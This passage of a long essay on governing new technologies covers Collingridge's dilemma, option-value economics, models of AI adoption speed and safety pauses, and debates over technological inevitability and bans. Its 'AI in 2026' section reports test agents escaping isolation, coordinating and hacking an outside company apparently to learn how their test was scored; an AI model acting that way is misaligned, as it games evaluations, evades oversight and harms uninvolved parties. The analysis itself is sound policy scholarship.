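People also usually know something about a new technology. Croy notes that forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the effects of electric cars than anyone in 1908 could have said about petrol cars. Parson makes a similar point about harms that arise in familiar ways. A new industrial process, for example, may release a pollutant that regulators already know how to measure and limit. Regulators often act late, after millions of dirty cars are on the road, but they have usually caught up. This is good evidence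 against the strictest form of the dilemma if the damage is reversible.

Parson finds three kinds of risk much harder to manage. Some come from a newly discovered mechanism, as with CFCs and the ozone layer. Others depend mainly on how people respond to a technology, such as the effect of smartphones on teenagers. The rest come from loosely defined fields such as AI, where a single name covers many activities with different risks. A rule for the whole field may restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work.

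### Assumptions about time, knowledge and power

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) identify three assumptions behind the dilemma. The first is that a technology has distinct early and late stages, but Collingridge is vague about where one ends and the other begins. The second is that knowledge means the ability to predict consequences. The third is that control comes from outside, mostly from politicians, although researchers also shape what they develop.

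Liebert and Schmidt think these assumptions no longer fit much of modern science, in which researchers pursue practical applications from the start. Society can then discuss the purpose of the research before anyone knows its results. Such a discussion may help when the purpose itself is dangerous, as with a weapon, but a good purpose is weak evidence of good effects. It would not have helped with CFCs, which Midgley also invented, because they were meant to make refrigerators safer.

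Genus and Stirling are more concerned with who has the power to decide. Collingridge knew that companies can afford more experts than their critics can, and that one scientist can dominate a field, as Kehoe did with lead. He wanted decisions to come from many interest groups, each with a veto. But Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how weaker groups could gain influence. They want developers to answer to the public for how open and reversible their work is, not just for consequences that nobody can predict.

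That is sensible, but Collingridge's vetoes would make it harder to end a large and risky project as well as to begin one. If Ethyl had had a veto in 1973, lead might have stayed in petrol for much longer. A system that makes corrections easy has to protect established technologies less than it protects the people who want to change them.

### Google Glass and changing values

The dilemma becomes harder if a technology changes the values by which people judge it. The philosophers Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek examined this in *Ethics from Within*, a 2019 study of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small display and a camera. They analysed comments under an online video about the device to see what the commenters meant by privacy.

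The device made people consider new privacy questions, such as whether a wearer could record them without their noticing. Kudina and Verbeek concluded that nobody can judge a technology entirely by values that people held before it existed. But if people wait to judge it until everyone is used to it, their values may already have adapted to it. Kudina and Verbeek recommend studying a technology as it first reaches the public, so that researchers can watch values begin to change.

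This adds a useful source of early information, but the evidence from Google Glass is limited. People who comment on videos are not a representative sample, and many had probably never worn the device. Google stopped selling the original version to consumers in 2015, so nobody could find out whether ordinary use would have made people more relaxed about being filmed.

### Early control without early bans

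Adam Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, thinks many scholars use the dilemma to bring in precautionary bans under another name. If late control is difficult, early control seems the only choice left, and these scholars call it "anticipatory" or "upstream" governance. Thierer complains that they seldom explain what such governance would do.

Thierer is right that the dilemma doesn't support a general policy of early bans, because people who know too little to control a technology wisely also know too little to be sure that a ban is justified. He and Collingridge have more in common than the dispute suggests, since both rely on trial and error. But Collingridge also wanted people to make sure in advance that they could still correct an error when they found it. Lead strongly supports Collingridge's view, since correction took about half a century after the first warnings.

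Parson supports stronger early action. He would let regulators restrict some research and uses before they know exactly which controls are needed, where waiting to learn more could be dangerous, provided they can later tighten, loosen or remove the rules. He admits that this would give technical experts more power and raise questions about their accountability. A temporary rule can also become hard to remove, because companies that have adapted to it may want to keep it.

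### AI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.

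Researchers had long warned that AI systems might cheat on tests or escape restrictions. But OpenAI had to run its agents to learn that they would do this together, on such a scale and against an outside company. According to OpenAI's own report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. That delay was very short compared with lead, but long for software that can act in seconds. Finding a fault in a test is better than finding it after release, but this test harmed a company that had no part in it.

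Meanwhile, AI has become harder to remove. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cited census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. *Tom's Hardware* reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77 percent in a year, much of it for data centres.

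These figures are evidence of different kinds of entrenchment. A data centre can run many models, so the spending ties companies to AI in general more than to any particular system. A firm may be able to switch models in a few weeks, but giving up AI would be much harder after the firm had reorganised its work around it. Most American firms had not reached that point. The companies that own the data centres also have a reason to promote AI wherever they can, which could produce a hedging circle like the one Collingridge saw in electricity.

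It is less clear that anyone could have controlled AI well earlier. In 2019 only a few organisations were building large language models, and hardly any businesses depended on them, so the power problem was small. OpenAI tried a form of early control that year by withholding the full version of GPT-2 for several months, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI gave up little by waiting and could easily reverse the decision, but the delay addressed only the danger that people could imagine from a model that wrote paragraphs, and could not have prepared anyone for hundreds of AI agents attacking a company.

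Some early controls would have needed less foresight. Governments could have required developers to report their largest training projects, isolate systems during dangerous tests, and let outsiders investigate accidents. These rules might not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI tried to isolate its agents and failed. But they would have made mistakes easier to discover, including ones nobody had foreseen. Such rules were also still possible in 2026. After the attack, OpenAI could pause some of its training without taking AI away from the people and firms already using it.

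## When waiting is worth more than acting: learning and irreversible steps

Collingridge wanted decisions to stay easy to correct, and Croy replied that without a forecast, nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth having. Economists can estimate the value of one kind of flexibility, the option to postpone a step that cannot be undone. If people will know more later, postponing such a step has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

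### The value of deciding later

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a piece of wilderness whose future value is unknown. People who leave it alone can still develop it later, but they cannot undo the development. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of keeping that choice open "quasi-option value". Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) and showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will take irreversible steps too often.

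Suppose that a technology yields 10 units as soon as people build it. Later it either yields another 100 units, with probability 0.6, or does 120 units of harm, with probability 0.4, and nobody can withdraw it. Building now is worth

10 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 22

Waiting a year gives up the 10. If nobody learns anything during that year, the technology is then worth 60 − 48 = 12. If researchers find out which case is true, people build only in the good case and can expect 60. The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to the value of waiting:

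60 − 12 = 48

A planner who ignored learning would compare 22 with 12 and build. Building has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth almost three times as much. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates this to a similar result about business investment, where a firm may do better by postponing a profitable but irreversible project.

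Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that quasi-option value differs from the value of the information to the whole decision. Without the information, people would build now and expect 22, so learning the truth improves their best result by only 38.

The research does not have to be perfect. If it detects the harm with probability q when the technology is harmful, and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 12 + 48q. This exceeds 22 once q is above 21 percent.

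The planner also does not need a precise estimate of the probability of harm, h. Building now is worth 110 − 220h, and waiting for a full answer is worth 100 − 100h, so waiting is better whenever h is above about 8 percent. A planner who knows only that h is between 10 and 70 percent cannot tell whether building now would do good or harm on average, because its expected value ranges from +88 to −44. They can still tell that waiting is better. Learning is therefore especially useful under deep uncertainty, where rules that compare only "build" and "refrain" often give no answer.

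Delay gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis. A few years of research may show whether a chemical is toxic, but will not show how a technology affects society over ten generations. Quasi-option value is therefore a reason to wait when people could discover specific harms, but it does little to address the cluelessness that Greaves describes.

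For waiting to be useful, somebody also has to do the research. The 1925 pause in sales of leaded petrol achieved little because the government never followed it with longer studies.

### When only use reveals the harm

Suppose instead that laboratory research reveals nothing and people can discover the harm only by using the technology. Waiting is then worth 12 and building now is worth 22, so waiting is no longer the better choice. A third option may be a pilot that costs 5 units, takes a year and reveals which case is true. It would be worth 60 − 5 = 55, provided that people can end it before it does any harm.

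Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a policy of this kind, in which a regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide between release and withdrawal. They find that a tax on harm cannot achieve the same result, because developers disagree about how risky their products are and the regulator cannot observe what they believe.

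If people cannot reverse the pilot, it carries the same danger as full deployment. Let r be the probability that a harmful technology escapes from the pilot and does all its damage anyway. With harm of 120 units, the pilot is worth 55 − 48r, so a moderate risk of escape is tolerable. If escape is certain, the pilot is worth only 7, less than building now or waiting. With harm of 12,000 units, a 1 percent risk of escape cuts the pilot's value from 55 to 7, and a 2 percent risk makes it worse than abandoning the technology. This is why Joy's worry about self-replicating machines applied to the laboratory as well as the market.

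A pilot can also miss harms because it differs from full deployment. If it would detect a real harm only half the time, a clean result lowers a 40 percent probability of harm to 25 percent. That is useful, but people could easily mistake it for proof of safety. A trial of CFC refrigerators in one town would have revealed nothing about the ozone layer, and a one-year trial of asbestos would have ended decades before anyone fell ill.

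### Whether better information always justifies more caution

The economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000) that expecting to learn more is not always a reason to be more careful now. In their model, using a product today may cause damage that makes people poorer later, and better science will help those people decide how much of the product to use.

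Better information will help later generations avoid the worst mistakes, so they will be better protected against whatever damage they inherit. This is a reason for less caution now. But they will also use the product more boldly if science shows it is safe, which is a reason to leave them more resources to do so.

Suppose that people later have wealth w and can stake any part of it on the product. They double the stake if the product is safe and lose it if it is harmful, with equal probability. Without information, cautious people stake nothing and keep w. With information, they stake everything when the product is safe and end up with 2w, and they stake nothing when it is harmful. If γ is the curvature of utility, as in Jones's growth model, the information multiplies the value of an extra unit of wealth by

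½ + ½ × 2^(1−γ)

At a curvature of 0.5 this is 1.21, so each unit of damage avoided today becomes 21 percent more valuable, and people should be more careful. At a curvature of 2 it is 0.75, and they should be less careful. The dividing line is 1. (For other kinds of utility, Gollier and his colleagues found a related condition: the strength of people's precautionary saving must be at least twice their aversion to risk.)

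Jones used values from just above 1 to 3. At those values, the prospect of better science would be a reason for slightly less caution. However, the damage in this example only makes later people poorer. When damage removes an option altogether, as in the wilderness case, the effect that Arrow and Fisher described favours caution, so the two effects can work in opposite directions. The irreversibility of a step is therefore a stronger argument for delay than the prospect that scientists will know more in ten years.

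### Learning from time and learning from use

Developers can usually choose something between building everything and building nothing. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast a new technology should spread through an economy. In their model, every sector can use either an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster but which may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the new technology will be unable to switch back, and the damage is greater the more powerful the technology is.

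Society learns simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. A sector should adopt the technology when

extra output now > chance of disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × later loss

In their illustration, the initial probability that a disaster will ever happen is 20 percent, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years the probability has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Half of the sectors that adopt would be unable to switch back. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the damage in a sector is one to five times the output that the new technology produces there. Their formula gives these results for two rates of growth:

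| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors adopt | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Share of sectors after 40 years | 78% | 30% |
| All sectors have adopted | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Adoption starts in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and it speeds up as confidence grows. Surprisingly, a faster-growing technology takes longer to spread. It is worth adopting earlier in the safest sectors, but the damage it could do also grows faster, and its benefits lie so far in the future that a few years of delay hardly reduce them. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

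Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they ignore part of the damage to everyone else. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax would slow firms down without correcting the order. A regulator could correct it by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and making high-risk ones wait.

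The weakest assumption is that learning does not depend on use. In the first column of the table, no sector uses the technology for 18 years, yet society grows steadily more confident that it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can often recognise misuses before a technology is widespread. That is plausible if a few firms already use the technology, but much less plausible if nobody uses it.

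Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024 draft, published in a journal in 2025). His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and with probability μ it also does a greater harm d. The chance of detecting a real harm during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so full adoption is certain to reveal it and no adoption reveals nothing.

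Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if μ is below b/d. If people can reverse adoption, the threshold rises to

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where δ is the weight of the second period. (The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from its own expected values.) If the harm is twice the benefit and the periods count equally, the threshold rises from 50 to 67 percent. A planner who thinks that the technology is probably harmful may therefore still adopt it, since a bad result would last for only one period and a good one would continue.

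Optimists should be more careful when adoption is irreversible. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 40 percent would adopt the technology fully if there were nothing to learn. If the planner can learn, it is best to adopt it in three-quarters of the economy and keep it out of the rest in case the harm appears. A planner who puts the probability at 52 percent would refuse the technology if there were nothing to learn, but should otherwise adopt it in a little under half of the economy to find out more.

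Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for information that arrives without use. The table shows how each kind of learning changes early adoption, compared with having no chance to learn:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Faster | Slower for optimists, sometimes faster for pessimists |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

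The kind of learning that is realistic depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same after release as before it. He thinks they work badly when the effects depend on how people respond. For example, generative AI might demotivate students at first by making their work harder to assess, and later help them by teaching each one individually, but a short test would find only the first effect.

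But his assumption that information grows in proportion to use is too pessimistic about small trials. Doctors have a good chance of discovering that a drug damages the liver without giving it to half the population. When each user suffers a harm separately, a small trial can reveal most of what people need to know. Wide adoption adds the most information when the harm comes from many people using the technology together, which is also when withdrawing it is likely to be hardest.

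### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm learns both from scaling up and from the passage of time, and some side effects appear only once the technology is both widespread enough and old enough. The regulator does not know exactly what the firm is learning or how much the firm cares about harm to others.

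Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap on the technology's scale, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. The firm may stay below the cap. This works because the firm in their model gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure. If even such a firm chooses to hold back, it probably has a good reason, so the regulator should let it. They also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would have reason to keep whatever happens. A regulator that threatened a permanent ban, for example, might want to abandon the threat after good news.

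The proof does not determine how high the cap should be, so the regulator still needs its own estimate of the danger to set it. The guarantee covers uncertainty about the firm but not errors in that estimate.

The dispute over a pause in AI development shows how much the estimate matters. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Business & Finance noted a year later that no pause had followed. Koh and Sanguanmoo think in hindsight that the request was premature, because people had learned a great deal from stronger systems, which had not caused significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack was a harm that came from learning about AI by using it, and people also learned from the attack.

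### When delay makes a technology safer

Waiting can help even if nobody learns whether the technology is dangerous, because engineers may use the time to remove the danger. In the worked example, suppose that waiting reveals nothing, but safety research has a probability s of turning the harmful version into the good one. Waiting is then worth 12 + 88s, which beats building now if s exceeds 11 percent. If the research always succeeded, waiting would be worth 100. Full knowledge is worth only 60, because people who know that a technology is harmful but can't make it safe have to give it up.

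Bostrom's timing model assumes a known rate of progress in safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that rate. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that fully automates programming and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. A company divides its computing power among customers, more capable AI and safety research. The monthly danger of catastrophe is

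(danger of running the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. His numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

The regulator wants to keep the danger below about 5 percent a month without delaying any advance by more than a year, since a rival might otherwise catch up. Without safety research, the final model's danger would be 57 times the ceiling, so the research has to halve it almost six times. A company that devoted all its computing power to safety would need at least 17 months to do this, and it has 30. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the group's judgments imply, no rule can meet both limits.

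Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of that level. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its models at the original pace. By then computing power has grown fourfold, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, but customers get nothing for 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as the group's judgments imply, 7.5 months of initial research would be enough, and customers would lose about 4 percent.

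A pause can also increase the danger. Ignoring the growth of computing power, each month of pause reduces the total danger by roughly

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge that people gain in a month, A is the danger still ahead and w is the danger of running the current model for another month. At the start, A is large and w is tiny, so a pause is worthwhile. After about month 16 the current model is already dangerous and little of the danger lies ahead, so waiting does more harm than good. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that restricts development to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model.

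In most of Gan's examples, the best time for a year-long pause is at or near the start, whereas Bostrom recommended saving it until the system is finished. Gan finds that a late pause, at about month nine, is best only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn from early models becomes useless, but nobody has measured either quantity.

The numbers follow from one group's judgments and are not estimates of the real risk, as Gan says. They also depend on the assumptions that regulators can measure the monthly danger and tell safety research from other research, and that the danger ends when the last milestone is reached. A danger just below the ceiling of 5 percent a month would add up to a 77 percent risk of catastrophe over 30 months, so the low figure of 8 percent depends on the danger staying far below the ceiling for most of that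 time.

### Why the advice differs

| | Source of information | Can people reverse adoption? | Does delay produce safety? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | The passage of time | Often not | No | Start late in the safest sectors, then speed up |
| Gans | Mainly use | He considers both cases | No | Adopt early if adoption is reversible |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Time and use | No | Only in an extension of the model | Cap the scale and adjust the cap |
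| Gan | Evidence on safety research, before the rule begins | Catastrophe is irreversible | Yes, if safety research is productive | Do safety research first, then develop |

Changing one assumption is often enough to change the advice. If Acemoglu and Lensman's society could learn only from use, it would learn nothing by waiting and would still put the probability of disaster at 20 percent after 18 years without adoption. If Gans's planner could learn as much in a laboratory, the planner would have no reason to adopt a technology early just to discover its harms. If Gan's safety research were unproductive, his year of delay would hurt customers a great deal and leave the technology dangerous.

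Gans and Gan disagree less than their advice suggests, because they have different harms in mind. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can survive and then respond to, while Gan is concerned with an irreversible loss of control over AI. Society can learn that chatbots spread false news by using them, but it would learn nothing useful from a catastrophe that left nobody able to respond. A single system may pose both kinds of harm, in which case a developer could reasonably release a weak version early to learn about the first kind and hold back a stronger version until safety research had dealt with the second.

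## Claims that a technology is inevitable

Advice about when to build a technology is useful only if people can influence when it arrives, or whether it arrives at all. Inevitability claims deny this, but people who call a technology inevitable can mean four different things, as the telephone illustrates:

| Claim | Applied to the telephone | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will eventually obtain the capability | People would one day send speech along a wire | Physics allows it and people keep looking |
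| Somebody will obtain it by a certain date | They would do so by about 1876 | Several inventors were close at the time |
| It will take a certain form | It would carry private conversations | Separate societies settled on the same use |
| It will have certain social results | It would unite humanity, as Carty hoped | Societies that adopted it changed in the same way |

The claim that a technology is inevitable can mean that it will arrive, that it will take a particular form, or that it will have particular effects, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same device on the same day in 1876, so the telephone would probably have arrived at about that time without Bell. But from 1893 a company in Budapest used telephone lines to send news and music to subscribers, so private conversation was not the only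 form the telephone could take. The two filings were also not evidence about whether the telephone would bring people together.

### The technological completion conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) makes the most careful claim about eventual capability. Its technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom compares the possible capabilities to a large box and research to sand poured into it. Where people pour the sand determines where it piles up first, but if they keep pouring, the box eventually fills. A neglected capability may arrive by an indirect route, or general progress may make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

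Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might never develop a technology that was within their reach, even though research continued. The conjecture applies only if research continues, and research could stop if humanity died out or if a very stable government with strong powers of surveillance decided to keep everything as it is. Bostrom adds that having a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it.

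Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that the conjecture cannot be strictly true. Civilization has limited time and matter, and the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He thinks this hardly matters, because the important question is whether an advanced civilization could obtain a significant capability if somebody wanted it. This version of the conjecture is more plausible but also weaker, since it allows that people may never develop a technology nobody wants.

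The conjecture also gives no date by which a capability will be obtained. Charles Babbage began designing mechanical calculators in the 1820s, and engineers finished most of one in 1991, although Sandberg notes that workshops in Babbage's time could probably have made the parts accurately enough. A delay that long would be more than enough for a government that wanted to keep a dangerous machine out of use for fifty years. Without a date, the conjecture is also nearly impossible to refute, because a capability that nobody has obtained may still come later.

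### A fixed sequence of invention

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner made the stronger claim that technology advances along one main path, because each stage needs the knowledge and skills of the stage before. Nobody could build a nuclear power station before mastering electricity. Knowing the principle is not enough without the skill to build the machine. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven device in the first century, but James Watt's engine needed accurately bored cylinders that no ancient workshop could have made.

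Heilbroner saw three signs that technology follows a fixed path. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, technology rarely leaps far ahead of what already exists, and people can predict some of what comes next. The scarcity of leaps shows that new technology depends on earlier technology, but not that there is only one path. The record of forecasting gives his view limited support because forecasters usually get dates wrong, although a sequence could be fixed even if nobody could predict its timing.

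But prerequisites determine only part of the order in which technologies are invented. People need lenses before they can make telescopes, but if five inventions are within reach and none depends on the others, people could make them in 120 different orders. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Earlier vaccines could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

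Heilbroner himself thought technology drove history mainly in a particular period, when markets had released rapid technical change and the institutions that might guide it were still weak. If he was right, stronger institutions would make a technology's course less inevitable.

### Simultaneous discovery

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264 such cases with Elinor Barber. He concluded that scientific discoveries are normally made more than once, independently, and that those made only once need explaining. He argued that many of these would also have had a second discoverer if researchers did not drop a problem when a rival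 publishes the answer.

The historian Derek de Solla Price showed that chance alone could produce the same pattern. He imagined discoveries as apples on a tree and researchers as blindfolded people who each reach for one. If μ people on average reach for each apple, the share of apples that exactly k people reach for is

e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

Merton's collection contained 179 discoveries made by two people and 51 made by three. In Price's model the ratio of triples to pairs is μ/3, so μ is about 0.85. The model then implies that people miss 43 percent of the available discoveries, make 36 percent once, and make 21 percent more than once.

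This is a crude model. Some discoveries are much easier than others, and the count leaves out researchers who gave up when a rival published, so the real μ was probably higher. People may also find later what they missed at first. But the calculation shows that hundreds of simultaneous discoveries are compatible with many missed ones. A list of discoveries cannot include any that nobody made, so it cannot prove that people make every discovery they could.

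Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but this is a narrower claim than that a technology is inevitable. If Bell had not invented the telephone, Gray would have. That does not show what would have happened if nobody had been free to work on the telephone, or if nobody had wanted one. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium in 1886, but they had learned the same chemistry and lived in countries where cheap aluminium would sell well. A treaty or a collapse in demand could have stopped both of them.

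### "The future of AI is already written"

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, make one of the strongest recent claims of inevitability. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order and way, whatever people choose now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that barriers can only delay it. They expect AI that completely replaces workers to come because it will be far more useful than AI that assists them, and they think the only real choice is whether to hasten it or let others build it.

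They rely partly on simultaneous discovery. Besides Hall and Héroult, they cite Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany, who first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. They also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later. This suggests that invention can follow quickly once the prerequisites exist, at least when a rich company is already trying.

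Their other evidence is convergence. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separated from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigated fields, cities with street grids, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They add that octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes independently.

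In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that the same societies also differed in the technology they used. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use carts, and the Maya built a straight road more than sixty miles long without them. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals that could pull a cart, but Drago points out that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. The Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything so complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Drago also uses similar examples from biology, such as spiders with eight eyes.

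Neither list of examples is a fair sample, because each side picked the cases that suited it. But the claim that technologies arrive in the same order is much stronger than the claim that societies often converge, so a few clear exceptions, such as the wheel, weaken it more. Wheeled transport did eventually reach Mexico, but Spanish invaders brought it. As Drago argues, the spread of an invention does not show that every society would have made it.

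Barnett and colleagues weaken their claim later in the essay. They concede that governments have restricted nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, gas and dams could replace it. They also concede that people have not cloned humans, but note that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They conclude that efforts to stop a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, although delay "may be possible". This position is far easier to defend than a fixed order for all inventions, but it means abandoning their claim about dates.

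Drago complains that this version is unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always say that a technology people gave up was not decisive enough. The complaint is fair unless the defenders decide in advance which technologies count. He also asks why a company should recruit people to bring about something inevitable. This is less convincing, because people can sensibly hasten something that would have happened anyway. Barnett and colleagues say they want to hasten it, and their piece ends with a job advertisement. Drago also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded a company that builds AI to support individual workers.

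*On Technological Determinism*, a 2015 article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, gives a better account of when to expect inevitability. Dafoe accepts a form of determinism, arguing that economic and military competition pushes societies toward certain technologies because societies that refuse them lose wealth, territory or independence to societies that adopt them. This pressure is strongest over long periods and among large groups. An engineer may be able to choose between designs even though a state at war has almost no choice about whether to use gunpowder.

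But competitive pressure can change. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the Mechanize essay ignores the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. States with a reliable agreement not to build a weapon face less pressure to build it than states that expect to be betrayed. Dafoe's mechanism therefore supports only the claim that a technology is hard to avoid while rivals can gain by adopting it and nobody can restrain them.

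The Mechanize essay is weakest in its claim about social results. Mechanize expects full automation to bring abundance and longer lives, but the essay gives little argument for this. Drago quotes Matthew Barnett's earlier guess that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. Mechanize has answered elsewhere that people could live on investments, government payments or charity. But who owns the machines and how much governments tax them depend on politics, so abundance would not be inevitable even if the path of invention were fixed.

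*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who accepts much of technological determinism, makes a similar point with the end of the British Empire. Britain was probably going to lose control of the United States, Canada, Australia and India, but how it lost control varied greatly. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died in the partition of India. The paper acknowledges that slowing a useful technology leads to deaths. But it argues that people who speed up a dangerous transition give society less time to prepare, and that they should defend that choice instead of claiming they have no control over what happens.

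### The record of restraint

If restraint never worked, the details of these arguments would matter less. Sandberg reviews many attempts to ban or limit technologies, with mixed results:

| Technology | Restriction | Result | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasers designed to blind soldiers | Treaty protocol of 1995 | Wide support, though armies have developed lasers that dazzle | Some military interest |
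| Environmental warfare | Convention of 1977 | Nobody has made weather control useful in war | Limited, because the methods were unreliable |
| Human cloning | Bans in most countries | The bans have held | Very low |
| Nuclear weapons | Control of materials, and political pressure | Nine states have them | Strong in some states |
| Chemical weapons | Treaty with an enforcement body | Occasional use, but far less common than they could be | Some |
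| Biological weapons | Treaty without an enforcement body | A strong taboo, but the risk may be growing | Some |
| Strong encryption | American export controls in the 1990s | The software spread anyway | Strong |
| Recreational drugs | Bans in many countries | Widespread use | Strong |

A technology's absence does not show that a ban worked. The effect of a ban is

chance of development without the ban − chance of development with it

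If there was only a 5 percent chance that anybody would develop a technology without a ban, even a perfect ban could lower that chance by no more than five percentage points. Sandberg attributes the success of bans on human cloning to very low demand, so their success is weak evidence that governments could stop something that millions of people wanted. The absence of environmental warfare is also weak evidence that treaties work, because nobody knew how to make the weapons reliable when the American military tried to make rain during the Vietnam War.

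Blinding lasers are a better test of whether a technology is inevitable. Governments banned them before they were used in battle, although the International Committee of the Red Cross said their production and spread had seemed imminent. It said this was the first such ban on a weapon of military interest since 1868. But armies had other ways to disable soldiers, so they lost little by giving this one up.

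Nuclear weapons are the strongest case of restraint against real demand, although governments restrained their spread and not their invention. Eight decades after Hiroshima, only nine states have them. This is partly because of treaties and political pressure, and partly because a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Biological weapons show how much enforcement matters. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against them and then secretly built an enormous programme.

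A ban can also lower demand by making a technology disreputable, so that few scientists want to work on it and few companies will pay for it. Most countries condemned human cloning soon after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody knows how much demand there would have been without that reaction. Critics and defenders of restraint therefore cannot tell from disuse alone whether restraint worked or demand was low to begin with.

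From these cases Sandberg concludes that bans can work when

- the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, or its use is obvious
- few people want it
- one body can make the decision and enforce it

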